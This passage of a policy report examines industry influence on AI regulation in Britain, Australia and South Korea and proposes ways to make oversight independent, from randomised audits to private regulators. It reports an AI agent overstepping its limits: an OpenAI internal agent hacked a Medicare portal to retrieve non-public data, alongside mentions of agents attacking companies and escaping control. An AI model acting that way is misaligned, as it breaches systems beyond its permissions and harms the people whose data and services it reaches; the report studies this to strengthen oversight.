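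Parliament and the Council had both written research exemptions into their drafts before Microsoft asked governments in 2023 to exempt foundation models "that are not placed on the market". Legislators wanted to protect laboratories and universities from paperwork, and few people then expected a model to attack another company during a test. If the research exemption does defeat the Commission, critics will probably still blame lobbying and cite Microsoft's request.

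## Do Britain, Australia and other countries show the same pattern?

The EU enacted binding duties for frontier developers before the campaign to delay the AI Act peaked. Britain and Australia both proposed binding duties in 2024 but had not passed any by early December 2026. South Korea passed a law, then suspended its fines. Companies benefited in all three countries, but the evidence that they caused these results varies widely.

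### How an investor came to write Britain's AI plan

Within days of Labour's election victory in July 2024, the government commissioned Matt Clifford to write a national AI strategy. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm that helps people start technology companies and takes stakes in them. He had been the prime minister's representative to the 2023 AI Safety Summit under the previous Conservative government, and he sat on the advisory board of the government's AI Safety Institute.

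Matt Clifford's review lasted six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). The government published the result, his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025 and made him the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities the same day.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in the foreword that Britain would work closely with "the world's leading AI companies", academics and entrepreneurs. But in his recommendations on computing power and data, Clifford doesn't name the people who suggested them. In the United States, anyone can compare OpenAI's letter to the White House with the finished plan. To make the same comparison for Britain, an outsider would need a record of Clifford's meetings and of what each company asked for.

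We know more about his investments. The department's register lists 40 direct holdings, including Helsing, which makes military AI, and Faculty, a British AI company whose shares he had sold by February 2025. None of the 40 is a frontier developer. As adviser, he could not make new investments in AI or take part in decisions about government purchasing. He also had to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. Read literally, this rule would have excluded him from most conversations about AI, so its effect depended on how narrowly officials interpreted it.

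These conditions applied to his job as adviser, which began four months after he finished the review. The register lists no conditions for the review, during which he had the most influence over the plan.

The register was also incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, based on documents released under freedom of information law, reported that the department had not disclosed Clifford's firm's stakes in almost 500 technology companies. At least eight of those companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that lobbied to exempt AI developers from copyright law. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* found that the register also left out his role at an AI investment fund. Clifford appears to have told the department about both the stakes and the role, but it chose not to publish the information. He said it was crucial to manage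 conflicts carefully and that he believed the department's safeguards did so.

Clifford stepped down as adviser in June 2025 for personal reasons, as Nugent (2025) reported in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*. According to his website, he now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he had this job in mind when he wrote the plan. Still, the person who now manages Anthropic's dealings with governments knows how British officials think about AI and which arguments persuade them.

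### What the plan asked of regulators

Clifford's first principle was "Be on the side of innovators", and he wanted Britain to be the best state partner for companies building frontier AI. He also wanted ministers to tell regulators to focus on enabling safe AI innovation. Regulators should run "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision, and report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation in their sectors. If regulators did too little, Britain should consider a more centralised system, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*.

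The law firm Bird & Bird concluded in *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan"* that regulators' focus had changed from "regulating AI to promoting AI". That slightly overstates the change, because Clifford also wanted the government to pay for more AI expertise inside regulators, which would help them enforce the law. But in a template letter, the UK government asks regulators to report annually on how their approach has "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". Having to show this each year gives officials a reason to put off difficult investigations.

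None of this directly changed how Britain treated frontier developers, because it had no regulator for them. It affected regulators in areas such as medicines, finance and personal data, whose rules matter more to companies using AI than to those training the largest models.

The UK government agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations, according to the law firm Wiggin. It partly agreed to proposals for a set of British media for training AI and for easier visas for some graduates, and it held a consultation on copyright. By January 2026 it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50.

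The government's reply to Clifford complicates the idea that an investor talked ministers out of regulation. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: Government Response* (2025), ministers accepted his recommendation to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. They also promised to consult on a law covering the "critical risks" of the most powerful models, and said they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing.

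The plan's emphasis on growth also had support from people with no stake in it. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reported. The committee also thought the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should shift towards opportunities, which is roughly what Clifford's plan did a year later.

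### The British AI bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to do this, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). A 2026 policing law lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by mid-October.

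Birhane and colleagues briefly mention the bill's delay as an example of governments weakening AI rules, but offer no evidence of what caused it. One likely cause is American politics, as press reports in February 2025 said that ministers had postponed the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration.

The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 put the bill back on the agenda. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to such demands that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK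 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train in California and sell in London.

By October, ministers were more open to legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to address AI systems that escape human control, and how companies could report serious incidents and near misses. According to Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI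 firms* (2026), the government then proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes such a clause and ministers use it, Britain could have something close to the EU AI Office's power to investigate without passing an AI bill.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new frontier AI law and a legal duty to test models independently before release. He said in an interview that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main reason was that Britain might regulate the companies and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result.

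Britain depends on a few foreign suppliers, and in an interview the minister responsible gave that dependence as his reason for not regulating them. Companies can influence a government this way without lobbying or threatening it, and no report of the interview mentions a threat.

Reynolds may be overestimating the danger. The EU has binding duties and large fines, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models there. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he took it back within days. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and companies have released some AI products late in Europe. A company might well accept a British duty to submit models for testing, but delay a British release to avoid an unusually demanding duty. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, maintains that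 Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Testing by permission

According to *The Guardian*, which Constantin cites, Reynolds's officials have a narrower worry that creating a regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models before and after release. Like CAISI in the United States, it needs developers' consent to see unreleased models.

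That consent has not always led to access. Leading developers agreed at the 2023 summit to let governments test their models, but within months the institute had been unable to get some models before their release. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

Ministers then made agreements with individual companies. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These agreements are not legally binding and cover much more than safety. OpenAI's, for example, covers sharing information about security, possible investment in British data centres and the use of its models in public services. The agreements with Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cover using the companies' products in government or research.

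This is not improper, and a government that uses a company's products has a practical interest in knowing that they are safe. But it means ministers hope for investment and better public services from the companies whose models their scientists are testing. If the institute found a serious flaw the week before a company announced a new data centre, its scientists would probably still report it, but ministers would have more reason than usual to handle the matter quietly.

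The institute has still published findings about companies' models despite its dependence. In 2026 it reported that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because hacking well also shows that a model is capable, and OpenAI has customers who want capable models. A report that a named company's safeguards had failed, or that it had ignored the institute's advice, would harm the company more. In May 2024 the institute published results on how easily users could get around the safeguards of five models, but it did not name the models.

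*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that there will be "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to require access, verify safety claims or stop a release.

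The committee and the officials both worry about losing access but draw opposite conclusions. If companies would withdraw their models from the institute because Britain created a regulator elsewhere in government, the institute's access is not secure, and a critical report could end it just as easily. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would remove that risk for released models, but Britain would still need some cooperation from the United States, where the companies build their models, to test unreleased ones.

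### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia came closer to a law. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a proposal for ten mandatory "guardrails". These would have required organisations to test AI systems, manage their risks, keep records, let people challenge decisions and show that they had complied. They would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to the most capable general-purpose models. Husic asked the public whether to add them to existing laws, create a framework for doing so, or pass a single AI act.

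Australian unions, consumer advocates and many researchers wanted new law, while business and technology groups mostly wanted the government to rely on existing laws, or at least stay close to other countries' rules. The split was much like the one in Brussels, but one of the most influential opponents was a public body, the Productivity Commission, which is the government's independent adviser on economic policy. In August 2025 it recommended pausing the proposed mandatory guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and worried that poorly designed rules would put some of that at risk.

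By then Husic had lost his place in the cabinet, after internal Labor Party bargaining following the May 2025 election. His successor, Tim Ayres, released a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 that set aside the mandatory guardrails. The plan relied on existing laws and regulators and a new AI Safety Institute, which had about A$30 million and no power to compel developers to do anything.

The plan matched what business groups had publicly asked for. Their requests are good evidence that they tried to influence the government, but we don't know how much this mattered. The government also had a new minister and a recommendation from its own economists, and it faced an American administration hostile to foreign technology rules. Any of these might have been enough to end the guardrails.

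### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, about six months after the government dropped its guardrails, an OpenAI agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

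Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. News of the breach took about three months to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
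| From OpenAI's record until it emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI recorded the breach only after a review that covered billions of agent runs, so the first delay was mainly a failure of monitoring. The second delay is harder to excuse, because somebody at the company already knew about the breach. The company then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for most of this third delay.

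A duty to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery, like New York's, would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, which is a reason to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report incidents. The rule would also have applied only if the law's definition of an incident covered the breach. California's officials decided that their state's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

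### Australia changes its mind

The breach became public in September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on developers that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to tell the government quickly about cyber incidents (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. These proposals go further on frontier developers than the plan Ayres released 11 months earlier.

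The breach was probably not the only reason for the government's harder line. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reported that the shift had begun before the news came out. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described growing scrutiny of data centres and plans for AI laws from 2027. The breach let ministers point to a victim that every Australian had heard of, and made it much harder to argue that existing laws were enough.

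OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new safety measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company did not fight back in public. Its response was sensible for a company facing possible prosecution, and tells us little about what it will say when officials circulate a draft law.

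Much of Australia's plan is still open to company influence. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the official review behind the change recommended only that the government "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review also suggested options for a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Developers' lawyers will want to influence what counts as "reasonable".

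The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish its findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Services Australia, the agency that had overlooked OpenAI's email, helped carry out the review. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That may be true, but the public cannot check it without the findings, and secrecy about an AI incident can protect officials as well as companies.

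### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and adds requirements for AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare and lending. Developers must also identify and reduce safety risks from models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53.

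The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year. It also planned to hold off on most investigations, except after serious harm such as a death. Delaying investigations is the more important concession, because no frontier developer would change its plans to avoid a $20,000 fine, but an investigation can reveal facts that lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or a tougher law.

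Korean companies asked for the delay openly. Start-ups and industry groups said that they weren't ready and that the rules were unclear, and one legislator proposed postponing the main duties for three years. The science ministry presented the suspension as a response to companies' concerns and a chance to give them guidance. Of the three countries, Korea has the best-documented link between a request and a result, but most of the companies that asked were not frontier developers. The minister in charge, Bae Kyung-hoon, had previously run the AI research arm of the Korean conglomerate LG, which develops its own large models, so he may already have been sympathetic to the request.

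South Korea could have suspended fines for small firms and kept them for the largest developers. A grace period can be good policy, because a small company that has never had to label AI-generated content may need a few months to learn how, and a regulator can use the time to train its staff. That argument hardly applies to a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

### Where influence is documented and where it is inferred

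| | Britain | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the strategy or law | An investor in AI companies, at ministers' request | The government, after a public consultation on guardrails | The legislature, with a ministry to apply it |
| What happened to binding duties | Promised in 2024, but no bill | Proposed in 2024, dropped in 2025, promised again in 2026 | In force, with fines suspended for at least a year |
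| What changed the direction | AI incidents brought new cyber proposals, but ministers still reject a frontier AI law | The Medicare breach, on top of an existing shift | Companies' requests for more time |
| What is documented | Clifford's investments, and ministers' fear of losing access | Business groups' public opposition | Companies' requests, and the ministry's response to them |
| What is inferred | That companies caused the bill's delay | That their opposition ended the guardrails | That frontier developers had a part in the suspension |

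Britain has the most obvious conflict of interest, but little evidence connects it to the missing law. The government responded to Clifford's strategy by promising to legislate, so whatever stopped the bill came later. Anyone trying to prove capture in Britain would therefore learn more from what companies and American officials told ministers after January 2025 than from Clifford's shareholdings.

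The hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test is identifying what the public interest was, and Britain does offer a good answer. A party promised a specific kind of regulation, won an election and repeated the promise in the King's Speech, so voters could reasonably expect the regulation to follow. Australia's guardrails are a weaker standard for the public interest because they were only proposed, and South Korea's law is a stronger one because the legislature passed it.

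Copyright is the clearest exception to the pattern of governments giving AI companies what they wanted. Australia ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training in October 2025, five weeks before it dropped the guardrails. Britain had not adopted one a year later, when Narayan cited copyright as a barrier to training. The Trump administration left the subject out of its AI plan. In all three countries, musicians, writers and newspapers had money at stake and organised against the change. Until the summer of 2026, few people could say they had personally lost anything because a developer failed to control a frontier model, so the companies faced much weaker opposition on safety.

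## What would make oversight more independent of the industry?

Industry influence enters oversight at several points, so no single reform would remove it. An independent audit is of little use to a regulator with no staff qualified to read it, and a well-staffed regulator can still hear mainly from companies. Wei and colleagues' study of AI policy experts ends with preliminary recommendations that cover some of the remedies in this table.

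| Problem | Remedy | Evidence that it works | Do Wei and colleagues recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors want repeat business from the companies they audit | Someone else assigns, pays and rechecks them | A randomised trial, in another industry | In part (independent funding) |
| The regulator lacks experts | Higher pay, secondments | Experience of existing agencies | Yes |
| Politicians can starve the regulator of money | A compulsory levy on companies | Mixed experience | In general terms |
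| Nobody can see who shaped a rule | Disclosure of meetings and drafts | Indirect | Yes |
| Companies are heard first and most | Guaranteed access for civil society | Examples, but few measured results | Yes |
| Companies hold the facts | Powers to compel information, whistleblower protection | Case histories | Reporting rules, but not whistleblower protection |
| One weak agency can stop all enforcement | Several enforcers with overlapping powers | Case histories | No |

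### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly pollution audits. The plants chose and paid the auditors. A typical plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The state's regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

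The system looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

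1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

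Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. For airborne particles, 59 percent of plants were breaking the law, but standard audits led to citations for only 7 percent, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

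The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre to which the four economists belong. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their effect reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to spend money on complying.

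Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because rechecks alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency, and side payments could easily undermine a higher fee alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for it.

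### What carries over to AI audits

Auditors have the same conflict of interest when AI developers hire them directly, as Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord allow. Congress or a state could copy Gujarat by making each developer pay a fixed fee into a public fund and having an agency assign the developer an auditor from an approved list.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Those organisations may also want a developer's consulting work or early access to its models, which would give them a reason to be lenient even if someone else paid for the audit. US law restricts the other services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit, and the same rule would suit AI auditors. Developers will object to showing their secrets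 to an auditor they didn't choose. An agency could reduce that concern by checking every auditor's security before putting it on the list.

Rechecking is a bigger problem. A second laboratory can repeat a test of whether waste water meets a legal limit, but two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A government laboratory could do this by giving an auditor a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour, or activity logs with a planted security breach. An auditor that repeatedly missed these planted problems would lose its place on the list.

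Plants in Gujarat also had a reason to fear honest reports, because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. A developer that gets a bad report under the Accord faces no penalty, so independent auditors might make the reports more accurate without changing what developers do.

### Paying for a regulator and its staff

Most regulators are funded by general taxation, which keeps them answerable to elected politicians but also lets those politicians cut their budgets, as the FTC has found. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites the US Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls, but Congress gave the bureau too little money to enforce them properly, and its computer systems were outdated.

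A levy on companies, like the one that will pay for New York's new AI office, gives a regulator steadier income, but it can also give those companies a say in how the regulator works. Drug companies pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work on new medicines, and every five years the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and the deadlines for its reviews. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, links these fees to faster approvals and to more drugs being withdrawn later for safety reasons, but it gives no source for that claim.

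A levy is less open to industry influence when a statute fixes the rate and companies pay it whether or not the regulator approves anything. The rate could also be low. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue on companies that together earn $100 billion a year would raise $100 million annually, ten times the maximum Congress provided for the federal AI testing institute in 2024.

The regulator would then need to hire people whom AI companies also want, and keeping them may be harder than hiring them. Von Knebel recommends comparing government salaries with private ones and paying competitively for technical posts. The regulator probably can't match the top developers' pay, but it may not need to. Even Ball, who doubts that a central regulator would work well, writes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired capable staff who accepted the drawbacks of government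 work for the sake of public service.

Secondments, in which a company or university lends the government an expert for a year or two, are quicker. Canada plans to bring in 50 outside leaders this way. But a secondee who expects to return to a developer has a conflict of interest, and will take most of their knowledge with them unless the agency makes training other staff part of the job.

The usual safeguard is a waiting period before officials may join a company they supervised. Von Knebel suggests at least two years. The research he summarises is mixed. Some studies found that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would make the prospect of a job less corrupting than it seems. Others found that commissioners who later went to work in industry favoured it more in their last year in office. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, so a strict two-year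 rule would deter some good candidates. A government could apply the full wait to senior officials and bar junior staff only from working on matters they had handled.

A cheaper improvement would be to train the officials who review conflicts of interest. One expert told Wei and colleagues that these reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know what jobs at an AI company involve.

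### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more experience, staff and legal power than any AI regulator, but it missed a fatal design flaw in the 737 MAX when it certified the model in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157.

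The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency but stay on the company's payroll. Boeing selected and managed these employees while it was developing the 737 MAX. After an 18-month investigation, a House committee's staff found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The staff listed five main factors, including conflicted representation (Boeing employees acting for the FAA), production pressures and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

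Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But later that year Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, which suggests that members of both parties were concerned about delegation.

Most of the FAA's budget comes from taxes on air travel and fuel, so Von Knebel's claim that the agency had become increasingly dependent on fees from manufacturers is doubtful. The 737 MAX case, though often attributed to money, therefore suggests that public funding does not make a regulator independent when the regulator relies on a company's employees to report problems.

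The Accord relies on a similar arrangement, since its second layer of control is a team of the developer's own staff. Such a team is useful for finding problems early, but it is dangerous for a government to treat the team's findings as its own, especially if nobody in government could have reached them independently. Evaluators who work inside a developer would be in a stronger position than Boeing's engineers were if someone other than the developer employed them and decided when they leave.

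### Showing who shaped a rule

Disclosure makes it easier to prove what companies' influence achieved. Von Knebel wants regulators to publish all substantive meetings with the companies they oversee, including the topics. He also describes how Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table with each new rule, listing the comments they received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

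If the White House had published such a table for the US AI Action Plan, along with successive drafts, outsiders could have checked whether the idea of a nationwide water permit for data centres came from Meta, the Army Corps of Engineers or somewhere else. Published drafts would also let outsiders see late changes, such as the shorter testing window in Trump's June 2026 order, without relying on a news report.

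Publishing records of officials' meetings does not make the meetings more balanced. Public records let campaigners count senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI, and most were with companies. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Disclosure rules can also push conversations into private dinners and phone calls, so the rules have to cover those too.

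Guaranteed access for civil society goes further, and its timing matters as much as the number of seats. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before drafting may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Civil society groups had no chance to contribute that early to the EU's Code of Practice. Four of the 52 members of an earlier EU group on AI ethics were ethicists, and the group's final guidelines left out proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

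Outside groups also need money to take part, because a small group can't spare someone to read hundreds of pages of technical evidence. Canada's energy regulator pays nonprofit groups and individuals to prepare for its hearings. A similar fund for AI could pay for computing time and specialists as well as lawyers. Consultation slows rulemaking, though. The groups also have donors and interests of their own, so officials would still have to judge whether the second opinion they get is right.

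### Getting at what companies don't say

Legal powers to demand documents and test models, like those of the EU's AI Office, directly address information capture, but officials have to know what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded almost anything from Boeing, yet House investigators found that the company withheld crucial information from the agency in several critical instances, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

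The same investigators relied on testimony from whistleblowers, who can tell an official which document to request. A stronger law than California's SB 53 would cover contractors and every employee, and protect reports to approved outside evaluators as well as to the government.

Protection against being fired may not be enough for someone who could lose a career in the industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, therefore pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Such rewards would work only alongside much larger fines.

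Having several enforcers protects against the failure of any one of them, but only if each examines some of the evidence itself. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March, while the US regulator, the FAA, waited until 13 March. But the Chinese and EU regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification when they first allowed the plane to fly.

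Overlapping oversight has already made a difference in AI, since Alabama could subpoena OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack even though California's reporting rule did not apply. But it also means developers have to answer similar questions many times, and each agency may assume that another is doing the difficult work. Governments could reduce these problems by accepting one incident report in a common format and sharing it among themselves, while each kept its own power to investigate.

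### Would private regulators be harder to capture?

Ball, who was later the main drafter of the AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, thinks that a strong central regulator is the wrong goal. Part of his argument is the familiar one about information capture, but he worries at least as much about other lobbies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and a single powerful agency would give them one place to press for rules that slow it down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's advice. Ball proposes a new institution instead:

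1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety standards and audit developers every year.
2. Each developer may choose a body and apply for its certificate, or stay out.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The commission reviews the private bodies and can revoke a licence. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection.

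The protection doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI would still have been liable for what its internal agents did in the summer of 2026.

The proposal deals well with some problems. Private bodies could pay market salaries, change their tests without waiting for a legislature, and specialise in, say, open-weight models. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards. His point about other lobbies is fair, though it applies more to an agency with power over every use of AI than to one that deals only with catastrophic risks.

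But the commission is itself a central body that could be captured. Ball would limit this danger by denying the commission broad rulemaking power, and by having Congress and the president appoint some members while others serve because of their government jobs. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on the FTC, a president could probably remove members of such a federal commission at will.

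The main question is whether the private bodies would lower their standards to win clients. Gujarat's old audit system is a discouraging precedent. It too had competing private firms with government licences, and their prices fell below the cost of an honest audit. Research on credit ratings is also discouraging. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a private regulator that lost one client might lose a quarter of its income.

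Ball argues that a careful developer would avoid a lax regulator because it could lose its own legal protection if another client caused a disaster. Gujarat already had a similar power to void a dishonest auditor's reports on other plants, but it did little because nobody was checking the reports. Ball also calls his version a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. A commission might hesitate to use it if three of the largest developers had the same regulator.

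In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to model a similar market. In their model, private regulators choose whether to pay for good testing, and developers see that choice before deciding how safe to be. Without the right payments from the government, regulators choose low-quality testing because it is cheaper.

Some invented numbers show why the type of payment matters. Suppose the government pays a private regulator $3 million a year for each developer it supervises, and thorough testing costs $1 million more than superficial testing. With a flat payment, the superficial regulator keeps $3 million and the thorough one keeps $2 million. Paying only for breaches that the regulator catches doesn't help either. Developers behave well under a thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and loses $1 million. The model's solution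 is to pay every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. If developers misbehave whenever testing is superficial, and the government discovers this with probability *q*, thorough testing pays better when:

$2 million > $3 million × (1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3

The government would therefore have to discover more than a third of the failures itself. Bova and colleagues found that a market with the right incentives could balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation, which partly supports Ball's proposal. But their model makes supervision compulsory, whereas his proposal lets developers stay out. Their model also pairs developers with regulators. Letting developers shop for a lenient regulator would increase the pressure to lower standards.

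Private regulators would be more likely to keep their standards high if the commission assigned them to developers and gave more work to those that found the most planted flaws. They would then compete on accuracy instead of leniency. This would combine Ball's proposal with the Gujarat trial. But the commission would need experts to design the flaws and recognise bad audits, so the government would still have to solve the staffing problem that private regulation was supposed to avoid.
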